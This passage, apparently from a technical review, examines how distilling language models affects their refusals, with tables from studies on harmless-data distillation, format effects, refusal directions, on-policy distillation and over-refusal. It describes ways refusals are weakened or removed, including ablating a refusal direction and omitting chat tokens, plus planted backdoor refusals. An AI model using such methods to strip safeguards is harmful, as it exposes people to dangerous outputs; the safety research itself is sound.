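Top-choice text about harmless subjects was therefore enough to transfer a large change in refusals, without the teacher's probabilities. The size of the change depended on how far the researchers had weakened the teacher's refusals. When a Llama teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, its student complied with only 5%. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs on the harmful test requests were garbled, so the figures at the next setting down, 94% for the teacher and 25% for the student, are more trustworthy. Konig and colleagues altered the teachers' activations on every prompt, including harmless ones, which could change the text in many places, whereas a backdoor is designed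 to leave ordinary replies unchanged.

The teacher and student in that study were the same model, which matters for hidden transfer through unrelated text. But *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) found a related effect between models from different families. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people in pursuit of a business goal and another to avoid them, then distilled both into students using correct answers to science questions. In later business scenarios, the student built on IBM's Granite model chose the harmless option 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the risk-accepting one. The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions. When Tang and Yen excluded these positions from training, the gap shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points.

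The same students showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests. This is weak evidence about whether refusals transfer, because the two teachers hardly differed on that measure, complying with 5.5% and 5.0% of harmful requests on one test.

The comparison by Mansurov and colleagues has its own limits as a guide to natural refusals. Most of its figures come from a single training run. When Sumit and colleagues trained three students from each teacher, the results typically varied by 1 to 9 percentage points. Variation of that size could not explain the gap between 85.5% and 1.5%, but it could explain much of the difference between the weaker triggers. The largest effects also occurred in students that started from the same weights as the teacher, whereas a developer who wants a smaller model usually has to start from different weights. The smaller students still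 learned some of the behaviour from probabilities, averaging 11% for Qwen and 31% for Gemma.

The planted refusal was also a single sentence attached to an arbitrary string. Natural refusals vary in wording and follow from what the request means, so a student should generalise them from related prompts more easily than a planted refusal, whether it trains on full probabilities or chosen outputs. However, fine-tuning on hundreds of identical refusals may have left a stronger trace in the teacher's probabilities than ordinary safety training leaves for a question about cooking or geography.

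## Distilling on harmless data and the student's own refusals

Developers often start with a student chat model that already refuses harmful requests and use distillation to improve it at something else, such as following instructions or answering medical questions. The transfer set then contains only harmless prompts. The developers aren't trying to teach or remove refusals, and the main concern is how many of the student's own refusals remain after training.

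Nearly every reply in harmless training data opens with an answer, so training on it raises the student's log-odds of answering and can weaken its refusals. Suppose a student answers 99% of ordinary questions and refuses 95% of harmful requests, and training adds 2 to its log-odds of answering on every prompt. Its answer rate on ordinary questions rises to 99.9%, a change few developers would notice. Its refusal rate on harmful requests falls to 72%. Training may also disturb the weights the student uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it could then answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones.

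In principle, training on a safe teacher's probabilities should limit the student's drift towards answering, because they leave some probability on a refusal, whereas training on a human-written answer pushes that probability towards zero.

### Three students before and after distillation

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured the loss in three pairs of chat models. They distilled Llama from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion, Gemma 2 from 9 billion to 2 billion, and Qwen2.5 from 7 billion to 3 billion. All three students had already been through safety training. The researchers trained each student for eight passes over 11,435 harmless instructions from Dolly, updating only small add-on matrices.

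The loss was half cross-entropy on Dolly's human-written reference answers and half forward KL divergence from the teacher. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same students on the reference answers alone. They also trained every student in two formats. The chat format wraps each prompt in the model family's special tokens for marking the user's turn and the start of the reply. The plain format omits these tokens and labels the text "Instruction" and "Response". In the main tests, all students received their prompts in the chat format, as they would in normal use.

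The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on two benchmarks. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. For HarmBench, the researchers used 320 harmful behaviours, each requested in five ways.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | Fine-tuned, plain | Fine-tuned, chat | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
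| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 17.8 or 28.7 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

After distillation in the chat format, all three students complied with more harmful requests on both benchmarks, with increases of 4 to 35 percentage points. The most affected student differed between the benchmarks. Gemma's compliance more than tripled on SORRY-Bench but rose by only 8 points on HarmBench, while Llama's rose by 4 points on SORRY-Bench and more than tripled on HarmBench. A developer who used only one benchmark could therefore have missed most of the increase.

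The paper gives two SORRY-Bench figures for the Gemma student fine-tuned in the plain format, 17.8% and 28.71%. The second is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the figure for the Llama student fine-tuned in the chat format. Gemma's fine-tuning results on HarmBench are the only ones in which the plain format did more harm than the chat format, so those two numbers may have been swapped.

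### What the fine-tuning baseline can show

In the chat format, the results of distillation and fine-tuning differed by about two points or less in four of the six comparisons. Distillation was clearly worse in the other two, on HarmBench with Llama and Gemma. The teacher's probabilities therefore gave the students no visible protection, although there was a theoretical reason to expect some.

This does not show whether a teacher's text or its probabilities preserve refusals better, because the fine-tuned students trained on human-written answers, not the teacher's text. The distilled students also used human-written answers for half of their loss. The comparison lacks a student trained on the teacher's own replies to the same instructions. Such a student might keep more of its refusals, as Konig and colleagues' control students did after training on an unaltered copy's replies to harmless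 prompts. But those students were imitating copies of themselves, so they had much less to change.

On two further benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the results table makes some students look almost perfectly safe after plain fine-tuning, apparently because it lists some fractions as percentages. For the Llama student fine-tuned in the plain format, it gives an AdvBench attack success rate of 0.0096%, down from 2.98%. That rate is impossible with 520 prompts, since one failure in two runs of the whole benchmark would be about 0.1%. The entry is evidently the fraction 0.0096, which corresponds to 5 prompts out of 520, or 0.96%. Six more entries for the Llama and Gemma fine-tuning runs look like the same mistake, and the improvements that the table calculates from them are also wrong.

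With these entries converted, distillation and fine-tuning again give similar results. In the chat format, the distilled students complied with 4.0% to 5.9% of AdvBench requests and the fine-tuned ones with 2.8% to 4.9%, compared with at most 3% before training. On JailbreakBench, the ranges are 6.5% to 11% and 5.5% to 12.8%, compared with at most 7.3% before training. The trained students still refused the great majority of blunt harmful requests, and most of the loss of refusals appeared on the broader range of requests in SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

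De Muri and colleagues' Llama 2 students also refused nearly all harmful requests when no trigger was present. A student can evidently keep most of its refusals after full-distribution distillation on harmless prompts.

### The effect of the chat format

With the same data and teacher, distillation raised attack success rates much more in the chat format than in the plain format. The success rate of attacks on Gemma in SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points in the chat format, compared with 3 points in the plain format. For Qwen on HarmBench, the rate rose by 13 points in the chat format and hardly at all in the plain format. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that chat models associate refusals with the tokens that mark the user's turn and the start of the reply. Training on thousands of harmless examples that contain these tokens could weaken the association.

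The researchers varied the teacher's format and the student's format separately for Llama and Gemma to find out which was responsible. Each cell below gives the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench and then on HarmBench.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama 3B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 26.7 / 12.2 | 16.0 / 11.6 |
| Plain | Plain | 27.4 / 29.8 | 19.2 / 14.3 |
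| Plain | Chat | 26.4 / 11.4 | 16.9 / 12.5 |
| Chat | Plain | 28.3 / 13.4 | 18.3 / 12.8 |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9 / 39.8 | 51.4 / 19.6 |

The figures suggest that most of the damage requires both models to use the chat format, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause. Changing only the student's format raised the rates by one to two points over the original model. Gemma did slightly better with a chat-format student and a plain-format teacher than when both used the plain format.

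The result for that mixed pair is hard to explain. Half of the student's loss was cross-entropy on reference answers in the chat format, which on its own had brought Gemma to 53.2% on SORRY-Bench. When a plain-format teacher supplied the other half, the rate was only 18.3%. Either the teacher's probabilities preserved the student's refusals here, or the mismatch between the two formats interfered with training in some other way.

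The teachers may partly explain the students' lost refusals. An appendix describes them as fine-tuned, and the Llama teacher's average score on ordinary tasks is 30.4, close to the 30.3 of a version fine-tuned on Dolly in the chat format and well above the 20.2 of the original 8-billion-parameter chat model. The same fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12% to 46%. If the students learned from teachers like this, they lost some refusals by learning from a weakened teacher and would have kept them with a safe one. But fine-tuning without a teacher did as much damage to Gemma on SORRY-Bench, so a weakened teacher was not necessary for the loss.

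The table's 29.8% compliance rate on HarmBench, for the Llama student when both models used the plain format, is particularly doubtful. Three other Llama students trained in the plain format complied with 11% to 13% of requests. One of them had a chat-format teacher, and the other two used different versions of the KL loss. The paper uses the 29.8% to argue that distillation weakens refusals even in the plain format, and to reject the simpler explanation that students trained in that format refuse more because they learned less.

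On ordinary tasks, chat-format distillation raised ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a reply matches the wording of a reference answer, by 6 to 9 points, and plain-format distillation raised it by 1 to 5. Mixing the two formats worked better for ordinary tasks than for safety. With half of the examples in each format, the Gemma student scored 29.6 on ROUGE-L, close to the 30.2 it reached with the chat format alone, but it still showed about two thirds of the increase on SORRY-Bench.

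Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in the plain format and deploying in the chat format when safety matters most. Their own tests of prompts in the plain format show a serious drawback, as seen in these attack success rates on SORRY-Bench.

| Student | Before, plain prompts | Distilled in plain format, plain prompts | Distilled in chat format, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 35.2% | 50.6% | 54.4% |
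| Gemma 2B | 19.9% | 41.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 44.9% | 57.7% | 54.1% |

Students distilled in the plain format lost many of their refusals, but mainly on prompts in that format. The HarmBench results are less consistent, with a rise of 17 points for Gemma and 5 for Qwen, and a fall of 2 for Llama. A company that hosts a model can ensure that every prompt uses the chat format, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the chat tokens. Testing an open model only in the recommended format would therefore make it look safer to its developer than it is.

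### Changes inside the student

A model may refuse less because it has become readier to answer everything, or because it no longer recognises harmful requests as well. Budathoki and colleagues looked for evidence in the students' refusal direction. This is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, scaled to unit length:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts) / length of that difference

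A cosine similarity of 1 between the directions before and after distillation means the direction did not change, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The projection gap is the distance between the two groups of prompts along the direction.

| Student | Similarity, plain format | Similarity, chat format | Gap before | Gap, plain format | Gap, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.99 | 0.53 | 368.8 | 355.8 | 175.6 |
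| Llama 3B | 0.97 | 0.75 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.54 | 118.5 | 110.7 | 83.2 |

Chat-format distillation rotated the direction substantially in all three students and halved the gap in Gemma, the student with the largest loss on SORRY-Bench. This suggests that the students had become worse at separating harmful and harmless prompts, not just more likely to answer in general. But the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the dataset the students had just trained on, and the researchers measured activations in the chat format. Some of the movement may therefore come from changes in how the students process Dolly questions rather than harmful ones.

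The team also altered the activations directly on 40 harmful prompts. Removing the refusal direction from chat-distilled students raised the attack success rate from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. The rate fell in Llama, but only because 9 of the 40 replies became repetitive or irrelevant. Adding the original model's direction to students distilled in the plain format lowered the rate in all three, to zero in Gemma and Qwen. These results show that the direction influences refusals. It would have been more informative to add the original direction to the chat-distilled students, which would have tested whether its displacement caused their loss of refusals.

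### Text against probabilities

*To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, compares distillation from text with distillation from logits, which Budathoki and colleagues did not do. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) briefly describe its results in the related work section of *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. According to them, the submission finds that both kinds of distillation can make a model less safe, and that the logit-based methods do more damage, "+50% compared to black box". Black-box distillation is training on text from a teacher whose probabilities are hidden.

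This figure is second-hand, and the description leaves unclear whether the 50% is relative or in percentage points. If training on text raised the attack success rate by 10 percentage points, a 50% larger increase would be 15 points, but an increase 50 percentage points larger would be 60. The description also omits the models, the transfer set and how safe the students were beforehand. The submission reportedly attributes the result to a drift in the meaning of the students' replies and greater uncertainty about individual tokens when they respond to harmful requests.

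If the text came from random sampling, training on full probabilities and training on the sampled tokens have the same optimum on average, so the gap would have to come from the finite transfer set. Full probabilities may move the student further from its starting point in the same number of steps, which would help it acquire the teacher's behaviour but also make it more likely to lose its own.

The direction of the KL divergence may also matter. When Budathoki and colleagues replaced forward KL with reverse KL in the chat format, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 51.4% to 41.3%, and Llama's on HarmBench fell from 39.8% to 26.6%. The other results fell by about 3 points or less. All three students still complied with harmful requests more often than before distillation, and the paper has too few repeated training runs to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

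In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, student models became less safe after training on a teacher's responses to harmful prompts, so harmless data is not the only kind that can be risky.

### A medical model copied from its answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, studied output-only distillation in a narrow field. They treated their teacher, the open medical model Meditron-7B, as if only its text were available. They used deterministic decoding to collect its replies to questions from four public medical datasets, and trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 of these replies. The training set contained no refusals. They then tested the models on prompts about subjects such as self-harm, bioterrorism and drug misuse.

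| Model | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before distillation | 46% |
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B after distillation | 86% |

In Jahan and Sun's study, the student was less safe after distillation than it had been before, and less safe than its teacher. They conclude that harmless answers transfer medical ability to a student but not safety.

The design supports a narrower conclusion. Meditron, the teacher, gives unsafe replies to two thirds of the test prompts, so it has few refusals to pass on, although the paper calls it safety-aligned. Jahan and Sun refer to the student as the untuned base model. A model without chat training often answers a question with rambling or irrelevant text, which a safety test may count as harmless. Training on 25,000 clear answers would teach such a model to answer questions, including dangerous ones, so part of the rise from 46% to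 86% could come from the student getting better at answering. A control student trained on human-written medical answers would show how much of the change came from the teacher.

The test was also small. The main set had 50 handwritten prompts, and the three percentages correspond exactly to 23, 33 and 43 of them. The student's increase of 20 prompts is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the student and its teacher is only 10 prompts.

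The starting point also matters for DeepSeek's six distilled models, which were likewise trained on text without a category for harmful requests. According to DeepSeek's report, five of them started from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that had not been through ordinary chat training. Only the largest, with 70 billion parameters, started from a chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so comparing it with that model shows how well it kept that model's refusals. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter student with the chat version of Llama 3.1 shows how far it falls short of a model with safety training, but the student never had that training to lose. Testers should compare the five smaller students with their base models, and score incoherent replies separately so that they do not count as refusals.

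### Developers' claims about copied models

AI companies have cited lost safeguards as a reason to stop competitors from distilling their models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It stated that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed more cautiously that such models have "in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards".

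OpenAI took a similar position in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), OpenAI argues that a model that copies only the original model's abilities does not necessarily refuse dangerous requests, even if the original does.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's October wording is about the models that companies release, so a tester can check it on the finished product. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards in place. This supports the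 claim for one model, but it does not show that distillation caused the weakness. Zhipu may have put less work into safety training, and there is no measurement of the model before it learned from American systems.

The February wording is a prediction about what training does, and the experiments on harmless data are relevant to it. They suggest that a student trained to imitate a capable model's harmless answers does not automatically acquire that model's refusals, and can lose some of its own. They do not suggest that refusals generally disappear. After chat-format distillation, the students of Budathoki and colleagues still refused about nine in ten of the blunt requests on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and CTGT's censorship study shows that harmless text can also leave an unwanted kind of refusal behind.

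The results may also generalise poorly to the cases that worry the companies. Budathoki and colleagues used general instructions and models of at most 9 billion parameters. The campaigns Anthropic describes focused on coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, and used much larger transfer sets. The companies behind these campaigns could also train their models further before release, and they can choose which refusals to teach. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

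Part of the disagreement comes from the word "safeguards". For a hosted model, these include filters on prompts and replies, monitoring and the power to close accounts. None of these are in the model's text or probabilities, so no form of distillation could copy them. A company that releases a student has to build its own. The word also covers refusals, which are in the model's weights, so training can pass them on, preserve them or damage them.

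OpenAI's published experiment measured capability. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company trained two students from the same starting model on programming and defensive security tasks. One student saw the teacher's full reasoning and the other saw only summaries of it. After some reinforcement learning, and with the largest allowance of reasoning tokens, the student with the full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the other scored 26.2%. With a small allowance, the student with the full reasoning scored 13.6% and the other 18.0%. These scores are a reason to protect the teacher's reasoning, but they do not measure whether either student still refused harmful requests. Testing the starting model and both students on such requests would have given direct evidence for the claim about safeguards.

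## Distilling refusals on purpose

A developer who wants a safer student can put harmful requests in the transfer set and train the student on a careful teacher's replies, so that it has examples of how to answer them. But when Zhang and colleagues tried this with replies from OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, none of their three students became safer overall.

### A careful teacher's replies

They collected o1-mini's replies to 28,190 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three chat models on the text for two passes. They could not train on probabilities because o1-mini's are not available. They then tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from another collection, which shares four languages with the first. GPT-4o judged each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant). By this measure, o1-mini itself gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the prompts. The table also shows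 accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Student | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, all replies | Unsafe, simple refusals only | Maths, before | Maths, all replies | Maths, simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

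Gemma's unsafe replies rose by 16.6 percentage points, and repeated runs gave a similar average of 19.7%. Qwen's smaller rise also held up over several runs. Llama's change did not differ significantly from zero, although it gave fewer safe replies and more invalid ones. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, got worse by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

Part of the increase in unsafe replies comes from better language skills. Before training, 87% of Qwen's replies in Swahili were invalid rather than refusals. After training, the invalid share fell by about ten percentage points, and the unsafe share rose by a similar amount.

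The researchers attribute much of the damage to what they call boundary refusals, which are safe replies that still engage with the subject, for example by discussing controversial history or steering a role-play away from harm. A judge model classed 33.1% of o1-mini's replies as boundary refusals and 57.2% as simple refusals. A boundary refusal often starts like an answer, so a student trained on it probably learns to begin answering risky prompts without learning where the teacher would stop.

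Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training. Gemma gave roughly half as many unsafe replies as it did after training on the full set, but was still less safe than before training. The two training sets differ in more than the boundary replies, though. The smaller set has about 16,000 examples and also leaves out the tenth of o1-mini's replies that fit neither group, some of which may have been plainly unsafe. The team did not test whether the students refused more harmless requests, which is a real possibility after training on thousands of short refusals and no nuanced replies.

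Mathematics scores fell by 4 to 9 points with either set, so the boundary replies were not the cause. Neither set contains mathematics, and the students probably forgot some of what they could do. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that distillation magnified o1-mini's occasional failures, but none of their experiments isolates that effect.

Filtering the teacher's replies and adding its reasoning does not fully solve the problem. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six chat models on safety reasoning written by seven open reasoning models, after a guard model had removed the unsafe examples. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful replies but did not reliably produce safer students. One student, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, lost about half of its score on general tests after training on the reasoning of a teacher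 with only 1.5 billion parameters.

The students' remaining failures were often due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many requests that had first received an unsafe reply, more than half of the samples were safe. The unsafe replies tended to be those on which the student's probabilities had changed least during training. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks when they chose, from eight samples, the reply whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. Training on the teacher's text had apparently made refusals more likely, but the student could still give its old answers.

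### On-policy distillation

Training a student on a teacher's refusals corrects the student's old answers only indirectly, because the refusals don't contain those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes the reply and the teacher scores it. The usual form of this method for language models goes back to two papers from June 2023, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues) and *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues). Both methods reduce exposure bias because the student trains on its own text.

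The loss is

L = E_x E_{y ~ q(·|x)} [ (1/n) Σ_t D(p_t, q_t) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply of n tokens that the student samples, and p_t and q_t are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token t, given the prompt and the reply so far. D is a measure of distance such as forward or reverse KL. Agarwal and colleagues treat the sampled reply as fixed when they compute the gradient, which keeps training stable.

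They used forward KL as the basic form and also tried reverse KL and mixtures. In their tests on summarisation, translation and arithmetic, students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with the older methods. They started from students that had already been fine-tuned, because the teacher's scores are of little use when the student writes gibberish. Gu and colleagues minimised reverse KL over whole replies.

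Suppose the prompt asks for help building a bomb, and the student usually complies while the teacher almost always refuses. The table shows invented probabilities for the first token of the reply. It uses the gradients from the earlier comparison of forward and reverse KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) also derives these gradients.

| First token | Student q | Teacher p | Gradient, reverse KL | Gradient, forward KL |
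|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.01 | +0.51 | +0.59 |
| Here | 0.30 | 0.01 | +0.05 | +0.29 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.98 | −0.55 | −0.88 |

An update lowers the logits of "Sure" and "Here" and raises the logit of "Sorry". If the developer subtracts the gradients directly from the logits, the student's probability of opening with "Sorry" rises from 10% to 21% with reverse KL and to 30% with forward KL. In practice the update makes only a small change to the student's weights, which also affects its responses to similar prompts.

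At the first token, on-policy distillation differs little from ordinary full-distribution distillation because the reply is still empty, but the two differ from the second token on. Suppose the student samples "Sure", which the teacher would produce only once in a hundred tries. The teacher then scores the next token in that context, and if it is safe enough, it will favour words that turn the reply into a refusal, such as "but I can't help with that". This gives the student a target for a situation that it often creates but that the teacher's own text almost never contains. The next update uses new replies from the student, so the corrections follow its mistakes as they change.

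*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a sequence. Before distillation, the student model answered a request for tools to scrape email addresses with "Sure" and a list. After 250 updates, it began with "I'm sorry" but then offered information about popular tools anyway. After 500 updates, it called the topic sensitive and recommended nothing.

The method works only if the teacher still favours safe text after an unsafe beginning. A language model given three paragraphs of bomb-making instructions may assign the highest probability to a fourth, even if it would have refused the original request. *EOPSA* (2026) describes this as a collapse of the teacher's later supervision. The teacher's guidance is therefore likely to be most useful on the first few words. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities for text it did not write, which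 rules out most closed models.

### Safety after further training

Shang and colleagues tested how well distilled refusals survive when a developer later trains the student on something else. Their teacher was SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before pre-training it, its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages, some as educational articles and others as dialogues with refusals. The main student was SmolLM2, a model of the same size with ordinary pre-training.

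For student-written text, SmolLM2 wrote two replies of up to 256 tokens to each prompt from SafeLM's safety data, and the loss compared the two models' probabilities. For teacher-written text, SafeLM wrote the replies. All students also trained on the same collection of ordinary instructions and safety examples. The team measured attack success, averaged over four benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning every model on GSM8K for one pass. General ability is the average accuracy on four standard tests.

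| Model | Author of the distillation text | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no distillation | – | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Distilled from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | Student | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Distilled from SafeLM | Teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Distilled from SafeLM | Student | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
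| SafeLM with the same safety training | – | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |

Before the mathematics training, the two students of SafeLM looked equally safe. Their scores, 0.31% and 0.16%, differed because of two replies on one benchmark, so a developer who tested them only at that stage would have had no reason to prefer either. After the training, the student that had learned from the teacher's text complied with three times as many harmful requests as the other.

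Student-written text was not enough without SafeLM's unusual pre-training. When the teacher had only ordinary safety training, the on-policy student ended slightly worse than one that had never been distilled. The student distilled from SafeLM kept its general ability, whereas SafeLM scores little better than chance on several of the tests.

Both students of SafeLM learned from its probabilities, and the experiment includes none that trained on its words alone, so the threefold difference can't show whether probabilities work better than text. The two students also differed both in who wrote their training text and in the direction of the KL divergence. The one trained on the teacher's replies used forward KL, and the one trained on its own replies used reverse KL. A student trained with forward KL on its own replies would have separated the two effects. Some evidence suggests that authorship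 explains the difference. At positions where the original SmolLM2 wrote harmful words, on-policy training lowered the probability of those words much further than training on the teacher's replies did.

The benefit was smaller with students from another model family. Their vocabulary was different, so the team grouped tokens that covered the same stretch of text and compared the groups using a third measure of distance. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, compared with 18.7% against one given ordinary safety training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. A cruder method, which matched tokens by their rank in each model's probabilities, left the smaller Llama at 23.6%, worse than no distillation.

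Enough deliberately harmful training removed the advantage. After training on mathematics alone, the on-policy SmolLM2 student complied with 21.4% of a separate set of unsafe questions, and the ordinary safety-trained one with 38.4%. When unsafe examples made up a tenth of the training data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from a fifth upwards the two models were about equally unsafe. SafeLM still complied with only 23.2% when a fifth of the data was unsafe. A company that releases an open model can therefore expect this method to give some protection against users who weaken its safeguards by accident, but little against those who do so deliberately.

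### Refusals outside the student's likeliest tokens

When teacher and student shared a vocabulary, Shang and colleagues saved computation by using only the student's 16 most probable tokens and rescaling both models' probabilities over them. If the token that opens a refusal ranks seventeenth for the student, it has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero even if the teacher gives it a probability of 98%.

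*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses 16 tokens but does not rescale their probabilities, and notes that a token outside the list "is never pushed up directly". Such a token still rises a little when the listed tokens fall. If F is the loss over the list, Q the student's total probability on it and q_j the probability of an omitted token, the gradient on that token is −q_j(F + Q). The formula is the same whether or not the teacher favours the token.

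The table shows how much is lost by using the shortcut when the student opens with a refusal once in 10,000 tries and the teacher does so 98% of the time. The figures hold if the other tokens have the same relative probabilities in both models and the 16 listed tokens hold nearly all of the student's probability.

| Loss at the first token | Gradient on the refusal opening |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, whole vocabulary | −0.98 |
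| Reverse KL, whole vocabulary | −0.0013 |
| Reverse KL, student's top 16, not rescaled | −0.0005 |
| Reverse KL, student's top 16, rescaled | 0 |

Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary hardly helps either, as the earlier comparison of the two directions suggested. When the student almost never refuses, the direction of the divergence matters far more than how much of the vocabulary it covers.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that this weakness of reverse KL is general in token-by-token on-policy distillation, and that forward KL does not share it. They tested this by teaching a student to use programming interfaces published after its release. The student learned to use them when trained with forward KL, or with the sum of forward and reverse KL, but struggled with reverse KL alone. When the student already had some skill at a task, reverse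 KL did as well or better.

Most students with safety training belong to the second case. They already give "I" or "Sorry" a fair probability after a harmful request, so a refusal opening will usually be among the top 16. Short lists may also do little harm in general. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 student on mathematics with the top 16 tokens and with the whole vocabulary, and got nearly the same results. But that student could already do some mathematics, so a better test for refusals would use a student that has lost them or never had them.

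The SmolLM2 student had only ordinary pre-training but learned to refuse despite the short list, probably because its other training data supplied the missing signal. The ordinary safety examples include written refusals, and cross-entropy on these directly raises the probability of the right opening, however improbable it is. When the team left this data out for the smaller Llama student, further training raised attack success by 13.5 points instead of 9.9. That student used a different loss without the 16-token limit, so the result shows that the extra data helped, but not that it made up for a short list.

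Developers can also choose the tokens differently. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) lists the options as the student's top tokens, the teacher's, their union or their overlap. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's top tokens, which will include the refusal opening whenever the teacher is likely to refuse. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) also uses the teacher's top tokens, plus one combined entry for all the others, to repair models that have lost their refusals. Its teacher is the original, safe version of the model for harmful prompts and the current model for ordinary tasks, so that the model keeps the skills it has learned since the original version.

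*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the student's list of tokens but adds one entry for all other tokens combined, and reports that students do worse without it. Like the ghost token for stored probabilities, this entry does not separate any refusal tokens from the others it covers.

### When the student refuses too much

Concentrating on refusals can produce a student that also refuses harmless requests. In one experiment by Strauss and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks. A 1.7-billion-parameter student refused nearly all of them after on-policy distillation that compared whole replies. Students that learned from the same teacher token by token did not have this problem.

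In the token-by-token version, the gradient on an opening word depends only on how probable each model finds that word. The version for whole replies also takes into account how well the models will agree on everything that follows. Strauss and colleagues show that it is equivalent to learning from an altered teacher:

p'(v) ∝ p(v) exp(−R_v)

R_v is the reverse KL divergence between the two models' continuations after token v. Refusals are short and predictable, so a student can match the teacher's closely, but the two models can differ much more over a long, helpful answer. If the teacher opens with a refusal 17.5% of the time, and R_v is 0.5 after a refusal's opening token and 5 after an answer's, the altered teacher refuses 95% of the time. This distortion shrinks as the student gets better at writing answers, but the student may have almost stopped answering by then.

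Gu and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2023, when their whole-reply loss rewarded very short or even empty replies and sometimes repeated phrases. They corrected for length and gave the teacher's probabilities a weight of one fifth when sampling the training text.

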